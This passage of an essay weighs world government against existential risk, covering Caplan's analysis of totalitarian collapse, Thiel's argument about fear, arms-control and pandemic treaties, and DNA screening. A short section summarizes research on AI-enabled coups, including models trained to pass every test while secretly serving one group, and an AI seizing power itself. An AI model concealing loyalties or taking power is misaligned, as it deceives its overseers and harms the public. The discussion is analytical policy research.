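These protections can also fail in a world of many states. North Korea has had a rich and free neighbour for decades, but its government stops most people from leaving and has nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. Bostrom also points out that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies. That variety would help if one region made a mistake, but not if the central authority turned bad and abolished it.

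Kant raised a related objection in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought separate states, even at the risk of war, were better than one power that had absorbed all the others. He expected a universal state to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. If he was right, the despotism would be terrible but might not be permanent. However, he was thinking of governments that sent their orders by horse and ship. Modern communications and AI could allow a despotic world state to avoid that collapse.

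Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) would cover such a regime if it created a dystopia from which humanity could not recover. The definition also covers extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilization. A small group might impose the dystopia on everyone else, or people might be stuck in a world that nobody wanted because they could not coordinate to change it. People might also be content with a bad world because they shared a mistaken ideology, so a world regime could ruin the future even if it were popular.

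On Ord's account, the regime would be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed nearly all of humanity's chances of a good future, even if it didn't last forever. A regime that lasted until a natural disaster killed everyone would meet that condition. If the regime instead fell after a thousand years and left people as able as before to build something better, Ord would call it a dark age, not an existential catastrophe.

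### How totalitarian regimes ended

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, refers readers to Ord's book and to the economist Bryan Caplan's essay *The Totalitarian Threat*. In the essay, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, Caplan asks whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

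Unlike ordinary dictatorships, totalitarian governments try to remake human nature. To do this, they need an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media, the armed forces and the economy. By the estimates Caplan uses, the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. But Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years, and both Communist governments became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died.

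Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and only their successors changed course. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and let some critics publish. Other leading Communists removed him and silenced discussion of past crimes, but did not bring back mass killing. By 1985 the party was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping won the struggle to succeed Mao and moved the country towards a market economy.

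Caplan thinks these systems fell because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects the common view that the systems fell because they did not work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

He thinks the most important reason was probably that they could compare their countries with others. Ordinary citizens heard rumours that people abroad were richer and happier, and senior officials could see it for themselves. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind its rivals, perhaps so far that they could remove it at little risk. Totalitarian rulers therefore had to choose between exposing their future leaders to demoralizing influences and becoming dangerously weak.

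A world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no direct evidence that people could live better. Caplan adds that stagnation could even help the regime, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". Having several states would not be enough to prevent this. In George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian states divide up the world, and officials in each see nothing to envy in the others.

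The evidence for this is thin. Caplan concedes that there are few cases, and that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc basically counts as a single case. His explanation also gives ordinary people a small role, whereas *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists resistance, war and failed succession as the usual causes of collapse. If resistance matters more than Caplan thinks, a world regime without foreign rivals would still face a threat from its own subjects.

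### How technology and world government could remove the weak points

Caplan is less worried about better surveillance than might be expected. It would make dissent easier to root out, but the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from sceptics inside the party who kept quiet until they were in charge. Even Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon might not catch an official who seemed loyal and had never acted on his doubts.

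Brain scans might expose such people, and new drugs might make everyone more docile. A regime could use genetic tests to keep independent-minded citizens out of the party, or it could breed loyal ones. Life extension would avoid the succession problem by keeping the ruler alive. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if doctors could have kept them in peak condition. Technology can also help a regime's opponents, as photocopiers and fax machines did in the Soviet bloc. Caplan accepts that this was true in the past, but he expects future technology eventually to give totalitarian rulers what they lack.

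Caplan expects a world government to develop peacefully over centuries. European countries surrendered much of their sovereignty without being conquered, and other regions might form unions that later merged. Governments might also create a world environmental agency, and one powerful enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' economic policy. The writer Robert Wright thinks people should welcome this kind of change, since having an international inspector search your freezer is better than dying in a biological attack. Caplan calls that best-case thinking, because the inspectors might achieve little and the government that sent them might later become totalitarian.

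A totalitarian world government might also be bad at preventing disasters. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. In both countries, people were afraid to report bad news because a warning could sound like disloyalty. But totalitarian states can be very effective once their leaders take a problem seriously. Stalin, for example, built nuclear weapons very quickly. A totalitarian world government might therefore closely watch every laboratory it suspected but ignore a scientist who warned that the danger lay elsewhere.

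### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents are free to choose | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
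| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two figures put the risk 250 times higher under political unity than under continued division. Much of this gap follows from the definition, since a totalitarian world government can hardly exist while the number of independent countries stays the same. The 25 per cent is more informative because it is his estimate of how likely a united world would be to become totalitarian.

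His numbers are hard to reconcile. If nearly all of the 5 per cent comes from worlds with a single country, the chance of such a world must be about 5 ÷ 25, or 20 per cent. But he also writes that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50 per cent, the overall risk should be above 12.5 per cent. He could avoid the contradiction by saying that members of a loose world federation would remain separate countries. He offers the figures as guesses that make disagreements clearer.

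Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, so the danger is that it would turn totalitarian later. He dismissed the idea that one nation or group of nations could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest, because he thought modern communications would let others copy the breakthrough too quickly. If he is wrong about that, keeping the world divided is less safe than it seems, and Bostrom's suggestion becomes more attractive.

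### Thiel's argument about fear

Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the excuse for a world government. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, makes a similar argument in religious terms. In an October 2024 interview, the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, he discusses two early twentieth-century stories, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, becomes ruler of the world. Thiel thinks both stories have a plot hole, because the Antichrist wins power mainly by giving hypnotic speeches. Since 1945, he says, a would-be ruler has had a more believable method, which is to talk constantly about Armageddon and promise peace and safety to a frightened public.

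Thiel thinks Bostrom's proposals repeat the mistake of "one world or none", a slogan from the early atomic age that made a world state look like the only alternative to destruction. He prefers to ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?", because both answers sound bad and people will look for a third. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, he argues, a government would have to monitor every keystroke, and it would then be powerful enough to control the whole world. He imagines an East Germany that nobody could leave, with "no outside left".

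Some defenders of large-scale government reply that it could leave most decisions to local bodies. Thiel answers that once people treat a danger such as nuclear weapons as absolute, the power to deal with it has to be held at the highest level of government. He doesn't want to stop technological progress, since he thinks a society without growth would become more autocratic. He wants states to keep trading but to negotiate every agreement sceptically, so that globalization never replaces the states themselves.

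Governments gain powers when people are afraid. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. In a 2025 interview quoted in d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, Thiel called one-world governance the "default political solution" to existential risks. But the past eighty years are poor evidence that fear leads to a world state, since the Cold War superpowers feared nuclear war for decades and kept their sovereignty.

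Thiel would also worry far more about the one-world state than about Armageddon because, he says, nobody is worried about the one-world state. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, Farrow calls a similar claim in one of Thiel's later essays untrue, and Bostrom, Caplan and Ord had all written about permanent tyranny. Even if Thiel were right, neglect would be a reason to study the danger more, but it wouldn't be evidence that the danger is more likely.

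By July 2026, Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe had developed the argument in two essays for the magazine First Things. They portray the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who talks about safety and global coordination. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this description exactly fits the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. He adds that the portrayal prevents debate, because nobody can discuss the merits of an AI law with people who think its supporters are serving the Antichrist. The point about fear does not depend on the theology, though. A treaty's critics can ask what powers it creates, who could misuse them and whether a state could still leave.

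### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

Thiel describes how a ruler might win support, but AI might make much of that support unnecessary. Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers who fire when ordered, officials who carry out decisions and workers who keep the economy running. In August 1991, hard-line Communists detained Gorbachev and tried to take over the Soviet Union. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Caplan thinks the Soviet system could have survived if its leaders had considered only hard-liners for the top job, but the hard-liners also depended on soldiers willing to shoot.

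*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this limit in three ways. The most direct is for leaders to replace people with AI systems openly loyal to them. A head of state might commission robots and military AI on the grounds that rival countries were doing the same, and have them built to obey him personally. He could then use them against a parliament or court that tried to restrain him.

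AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A developer might train a model to behave normally in every test but secretly serve a particular person or group when it mattered. If the army and the civil service both used the model, people plotting to seize power would not need to recruit any officers. If the model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. Coups normally need many skilled helpers, any of whom might reveal the plot. The head of an AI company could instead have millions of copies of its best model work on a coup, while everyone who might stop him had only weaker systems.

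An AI-enabled coup would normally give someone control of a country, not the world. It would become a global problem if that country could dominate the rest, or if similar coups in all the powerful countries left a world of several tyrannies, like Orwell's. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself and rule without anyone having chosen it.

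### How AI could preserve a regime's goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI could also solve the problem of ageing for a ruler who no longer needed other people. They think it would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any goals, and to build institutions that competently pursued those goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They call this lock-in.

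The argument rests on the fact that computer files, unlike people, can be copied exactly. A human successor always differs from the ruler, and even loyal followers change their minds. A computer can also use copies of a file to correct one another. Suppose each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage between checks, and the computer restores the value held by most copies. With three copies, the chance of restoring the wrong value is about three in a million for each bit at each check. With 15 copies of a million-bit file, checked daily, the chance of losing even one bit in a million years would be about two in a million.

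An AI with those goals could be copied and checked in a similar way. If one copy began to doubt the regime, the others could shut it down and restart from the original. This would remove the danger from party members who hid their doubts. Copies in different places could survive a fire or an earthquake, and an AI would never need a younger replacement. AIs doing research might also supply the inventions that isolated regimes used to lack, so even a regime with foreign rivals could cut off contact without falling as far behind.

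### What stability does to a regime's lifespan

Small changes in a regime's yearly chance of collapse make a large difference to how long it lasts. If that chance is p every year, the regime has a (1 − p)ᵗ chance of surviving t years. Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having collapsed, is ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p).

| Yearly chance of collapse | Half-life | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
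|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

To have an even chance of lasting Caplan's thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07 per cent. Removing most of the causes of collapse would not be enough. Suppose a yearly risk of 2 per cent consists of 1 per cent from foreign rivals, 0.7 per cent from succession and 0.3 per cent from everything else. A world government with an immortal ruler would remove the foreign rivals and most of the succession problem, but the 0.3 per cent from everything else would alone give it an even chance of collapsing within about 230 years.

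Nobody knows the true yearly risk that such a regime would end, and this uncertainty makes very long tyrannies more likely than an average would suggest. Suppose a new world regime had a 90 per cent chance of being the fragile kind in the table's first row and a 10 per cent chance of being the stable kind in its last. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 9 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the regime was stable from the start. If it instead faced the average of the two risks, a constant 1.8 per cent a year, it would have practically no chance of lasting that long.

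The formula also assumes that the risk never changes, but a real regime might be weakest in its first years or when a leader dies. If the regime got better at suppressing opposition, surviving its first century would make it more likely to survive its second.

### Reasons to doubt permanent tyranny

A world regime could still collapse from within. It would have no foreign enemies, but its generals, provinces or ruling families could fight one another, as factions have done in many empires. Rivals would have fewer ways to resist if one person controlled all the AI systems, but if the regime had several founders, they would first have to agree on whose orders the systems should follow. Copies of an AI could also come into conflict if they learned different things from different tasks. The regime could prevent this by resetting them often, but they would then forget what they had learned.

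The regime might also make a fatal mistake. An AI adviser need not fear punishment for reporting bad news, but a ruler could still ignore its warnings, as Stalin ignored those of his spies. Exact copies of an AI would share its blind spots, so checking them against one another would not reveal an error in the original. A mistake that ended the regime would not necessarily free its subjects, since the regime might fail by overlooking a pathogen that killed everyone.

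A preserved goal can also become hard to apply as circumstances change. Suppose a ruler orders his AI to keep his family in power forever. After a few centuries he might have a million descendants, some genetically engineered and some existing only as digital minds. Somebody would have to decide which ones counted. They could ask a copy of the ruler's mind, but the copy would either know nothing about the new world or have to learn about it, which might change its views.

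Critics of lock-in also doubt that an AI's goals would be stored separately from its knowledge. If the goals were spread through everything it had learned, learning more could change them even while every stored copy remained intact. Finnveden and colleagues' case is stronger for AI systems whose goals can be separated from the rest of their thinking, or that do not need to keep learning. No one yet knows whether a highly capable AI could be built that way.

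These objections make a tyranny lasting a trillion years less believable than one lasting a few thousand, but a few thousand years would be bad enough. Even a regime that eventually fell might leave humanity unable to recover. Ord's test is whether people would still have a good chance of a worthwhile future afterwards.

### Weighing extinction against tyranny

A world authority could reduce one existential risk while increasing another. In a hypothetical case, it cuts the chance of extinction this century from 10 to 4 per cent but raises the chance of lasting tyranny from 1 to 5 per cent. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and lasting tyranny as a loss of k, and the two outcomes are mutually exclusive, the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.01k without the authority and 0.04 + 0.05k with it. The authority is therefore worthwhile only if k is less than 1.5, meaning that lasting tyranny is less than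 1.5 times as bad as extinction.

The total risk of catastrophe falls from 11 to 9 per cent under this authority, so someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should accept it, but someone who thinks lasting tyranny is twice as bad as extinction should reject it. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and people who would rather die than live under such a regime may agree. Others would put k well below 1, because the victims of a tyranny might still have lives worth living and their descendants might one day be free.

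The answer changes quickly with the other numbers.

| Extinction risk falls from 10% to | Risk of lasting tyranny rises from 1% to | Authority is worthwhile if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 3 |
| 4% | 5% | 1.5 |
| 4% | 13% | 0.5 |
| 8% | 5% | 0.5 |

Estimates of extinction risk are largely personal judgements, and researchers cannot measure how a world authority would affect that risk because none has ever existed. The best-known totalitarian regimes each ruled one country or bloc, so their history is weak evidence of how often a world government would become totalitarian. Caplan's estimate of 25 per cent covers a thousand years, and he presents it as a guess.

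The risks are also linked, because a tyrant would want to take over the same powers that prevent extinction. A design that kept the protection but made the powers harder to seize would improve the trade-off for almost everyone, whatever value of k they chose. Without such a design, people could agree on every probability and still disagree about the authority, because they cannot measure how much worse, or better, a lasting tyranny would be than extinction.

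## What international agreements on pandemics and weapons have achieved

If sovereign states can control catastrophic risks by agreement, nobody needs to accept the dangers of a world authority. States have made many such agreements since 1945. They eradicated smallpox, but they also signed a ban on biological weapons that the Soviet Union secretly broke for at least 15 years. How well each agreement has worked has depended in large part on what outsiders could inspect, how much states had to give up to comply, and who punished violators.

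### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against it in 1958. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, stepped up the campaign in 1967, when the disease still infected more than 10 million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO's member states declared it eradicated in 1980.

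Every country had to take part in eradicating smallpox, because the virus could have spread again from a single remaining outbreak. But the WHO could not order any government to vaccinate its people or penalize those that refused. It supplied vaccine, advisers and a common method, and national health workers did most of the work. Ethiopia, whose officials preferred to concentrate on malaria, did not start its campaign until 1971 and was one of the last countries to eliminate the disease.

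Self-interest gave countries much of the incentive to eradicate smallpox that a world government might otherwise have had to provide. From 1967, the eradication campaign cost about $300 million, including roughly $100 million in international contributions. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year on smallpox vaccination and quarantine, so even if it had paid the entire international share, it would have recovered the money within a year of ending those measures.

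Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal hosts, its rash was easy to recognise, and one dose of a cheap vaccine gave long protection, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people nearby. Vaccinators in South Asia sometimes forced their way into homes, but they acted for national governments.

No government openly wanted smallpox to survive, but the Soviet Union, which had proposed the eradication campaign and donated much of the vaccine, was secretly producing the virus as a weapon.

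### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, puts the membership at 189 countries and points out that no independent body inspects them. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. The convention has about four permanent staff and, according to Toby Ord, a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

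The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the same time. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization. At its peak, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

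Inspectors might have found a programme as large as the Soviet Union's, but smaller ones are much harder to detect. The same fermenters can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a laboratory that destroys its stock can regrow it from a small sample. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required members to declare relevant facilities, accept visits and allow investigations of suspicious sites. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Both concerns were reasonable, but even imperfect inspections would have made it harder to repeat the Soviet programme.

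Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a new working group in 2022. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of its draft report, formally or informally, by the end of August 2026. That percentage overstates how close they are to a deal, because every delegation has a veto and can withdraw its agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned whether verification should be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes a dispute between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse exports.

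The group's last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The draft would create one body to review scientific developments and another to support international cooperation and assistance. It would leave verification to further talks, so the convention will still have no inspectors even if the group succeeds.

The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack. *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia, China and 16 other countries want to review the procedures, which have not changed since 1990. These investigations respond to alleged attacks, so they cannot replace inspections that look for a secret weapons programme before an attack.

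### Health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

The convention covers only deliberate weapons programmes. The main rules for outbreaks of any origin are the International Health Regulations, a legally binding agreement with 196 parties. A government that finds a possible international health emergency must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. Governments must also maintain the laboratories and monitoring needed to detect one. The WHO can ask questions and publish advice, but cannot enter a country without permission or fine a government that hides an outbreak.

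Governments also have a reason to delay reporting an outbreak if they expect other countries to respond with travel restrictions. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days.

The WHO planned to spend $4.2 billion on its main programmes in 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than it had originally proposed. It made the cut after the United States, one of its largest funders, announced it would leave. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News, reports that the United States says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, and that it rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations.

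The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, is meant to improve the response to the next pandemic, but it is not yet binding. Negotiators postponed the most difficult part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Countries cannot start ratifying the agreement until the annex is complete, and it will need 60 ratifications to take effect, according to The Straits Times' *Jolted by Ebola, countries try again to finish pandemic treaty* (2026). Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, and talks in November also ended without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators claimed significant progress and scheduled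 three more rounds for January, February and March.

Under the basic bargain, countries share samples and genetic data quickly and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production as they made it, at least half of that as a donation. Which manufacturers count as participating depends on the annex. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries fear that they could not then hold companies to the bargain, because nobody would know which ones had used the data. Delegates were still negotiating the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" in September, according to *WHO Member States proceed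 carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an advocacy group's account.

If governments meet the new deadline, they will finish nearly seven and a half years after the first known COVID-19 cases, and they will still have to ratify the agreement. This supports Bostrom's argument that governments take too long to agree, even though COVID-19 killed millions of people and gave every government a reason to cooperate, and an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 was a further warning. The agreement would also do more to help the world respond to an outbreak than to stop someone from starting one. It explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination, so it is much closer to an ordinary treaty than to a world government.

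### Rules for screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order could stop some attacks early by screening sequences and customers, but *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that no binding global standard requires all of them to do so. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes an international technical standard published in 2024, which countries do not have to adopt. The United Kingdom issued guidance to suppliers and customers that year, and the European Union has no fully harmonized screening requirement.

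On 5 November 2026, the United States strengthened its rules on synthetic DNA. The new policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify its customers and report suspicious orders. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorized, except for limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

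Laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. This figure doesn't show what share of attackers the policy would stop, because an attacker can choose a route the policy doesn't cover. Other laws apply regardless of funding. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* points out that suppliers must not provide certain regulated toxin sequences or export-controlled sequences to unauthorized people.

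Some DNA suppliers want stricter rules because they lose business to less careful rivals. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer. He also warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence until it no longer resembles anything in the screening databases. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents a June 2026 open letter asking for legislation, signed by the heads of several AI companies and leaders of DNA manufacturers. A Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Congress had not passed it by mid-November.

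### Nuclear weapons

Governments came closest to creating a world authority over a dangerous technology in 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and owned or managed every plant able to make bomb material. It could also have licensed and inspected safer uses of atomic energy, such as small research reactors.

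The advisers who developed the original idea did not think inspectors could reliably police nuclear plants run by rival governments, because a plant could switch from peaceful to military work. Under international ownership, a secret national plant would be a violation whatever its stated purpose.

The Baruch Plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control was set up. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, and the Soviet Union refused. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.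 Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected any version of the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is much less ambitious. It allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and requires them to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members promise not to acquire such weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to military use. The agency spends roughly €160 million a year on this and can refer a violator to the Security Council.

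In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, far below the Cold War peak of about 70,000. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and sanctions have not made it disarm. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991.

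AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the treaty's 191 members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. The treaty remains in force. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on a dispute over Iran. Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade, though it said its programme was civilian, and had not let inspectors into sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and President Trump said the war was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired the same month.

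Inspection can therefore work fairly well even though enforcement depends on what the most powerful states choose to do. They can bomb a weaker country they accuse of violations, but nobody can force them to disarm. A world government might apply the rules more evenly, but Baruch's plan failed partly because a great power would not accept an authority able to punish it.

### The Montreal Protocol and trade measures

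The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that an agreement can put pressure on reluctant states without an army or a world court. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with non-members. They also restricted imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those that stayed out had fewer countries to trade these goods with.

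In a simple example, phasing out the chemicals costs a country $40 million a year, while losing all its trade in the affected goods would cost $100 million. The country gains by joining once members account for more than 40 per cent of that trade. If other members pay half its phase-out costs, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Each new member increases the pressure on the remaining countries to join, because they lose more trade by staying out.

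The protocol used both methods. It gave developing countries extra time, and in 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund to help them pay for the change. China and India, which had stayed out until then, soon joined. The protocol now covers every UN member, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

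Outsiders can also detect violations from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen unexpectedly. They later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted against illegal production.

A similar trade rule could spread DNA screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Such a rule should work well on companies that want American customers, but it gives suppliers with only local customers no reason to screen. A government that wants a secret weapon may also accept heavy trade losses, as North Korea has.

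### Why an engineered pandemic is harder to control

| Danger | Can outsiders detect it? | Are the key materials scarce? | Whose behaviour has to change? | How costly is compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural smallpox | Yes, from its rash | There were none to control | Every government with outbreaks | Low compared with the savings |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Yes, from air samples | Yes, few companies made the chemicals | Governments and a limited number of companies | Low once substitutes existed |
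| Nuclear weapons | Often, because large plants and tests are hard to hide | Yes, enriched uranium and plutonium | Governments | High for states that fear attack |
| State biological weapons | Rarely | No | Governments | Low for states with other ways to defend themselves |
| A pandemic engineered by a small group | Rarely before its release | Partly, while attackers have to buy DNA | Possibly thousands of people and laboratories | Low for most laboratories, but attackers will not comply |

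Efforts to prevent an engineered pandemic lack nearly everything that helped the successful agreements. The people who might release a pathogen are also not parties to any treaty. Governments can keep a promise not to build nuclear weapons mainly by restraining themselves, but to prevent an engineered pandemic they would have to promise to control other people, and some could try sincerely and still fail.

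In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every member state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A committee collects reports on what countries have done, but it has no inspectors with a right to enter laboratories. The resolution could give stronger rules a legal basis, though any of the Council's five permanent members could veto them.

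Governments might also make the danger easier to control. If all DNA suppliers screened orders and every synthesizer blocked unauthorized work, an attacker would need an unlocked synthesizer, which would be scarce. Merely possessing one could then be a violation, as a secret uranium plant would have been under the Baruch Plan. This would require agreement among the countries that make the machines and their main parts, which is easier than persuading every country to watch every biologist. However, it would stop working once people could easily build the machines themselves.

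### Success or luck

Supporters of partial governance can point out that countries eradicated smallpox and phased out nearly all ozone-destroying chemicals without a world government, and that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared. Richard Guthrie argues in CBW Events that the bioweapons convention, despite its lack of inspectors, deserves much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread.

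The convention may have had less influence than this suggests. Biological weapons are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the side that uses them, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before the convention existed. The Soviet Union, the state that most wanted them after the convention took effect, ignored it. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, the attack failed because the cult used a harmless vaccine strain, not because of the convention or the Japanese police.

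Luck may also explain much of the nuclear record. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. If the risk of nuclear war since 1946 has been 0.1 per cent a year, because deterrence and agreements work well, the chance of 80 years without one would be 92 per cent. If the risk has been 1 per cent a year, that chance would be 45 per cent, and humanity has been fairly lucky. Someone who initially thought these two levels of risk equally likely should now think the lower one about 67 per cent likely. The record is strong evidence against an annual risk of 5 per cent, which would give less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 80 years.

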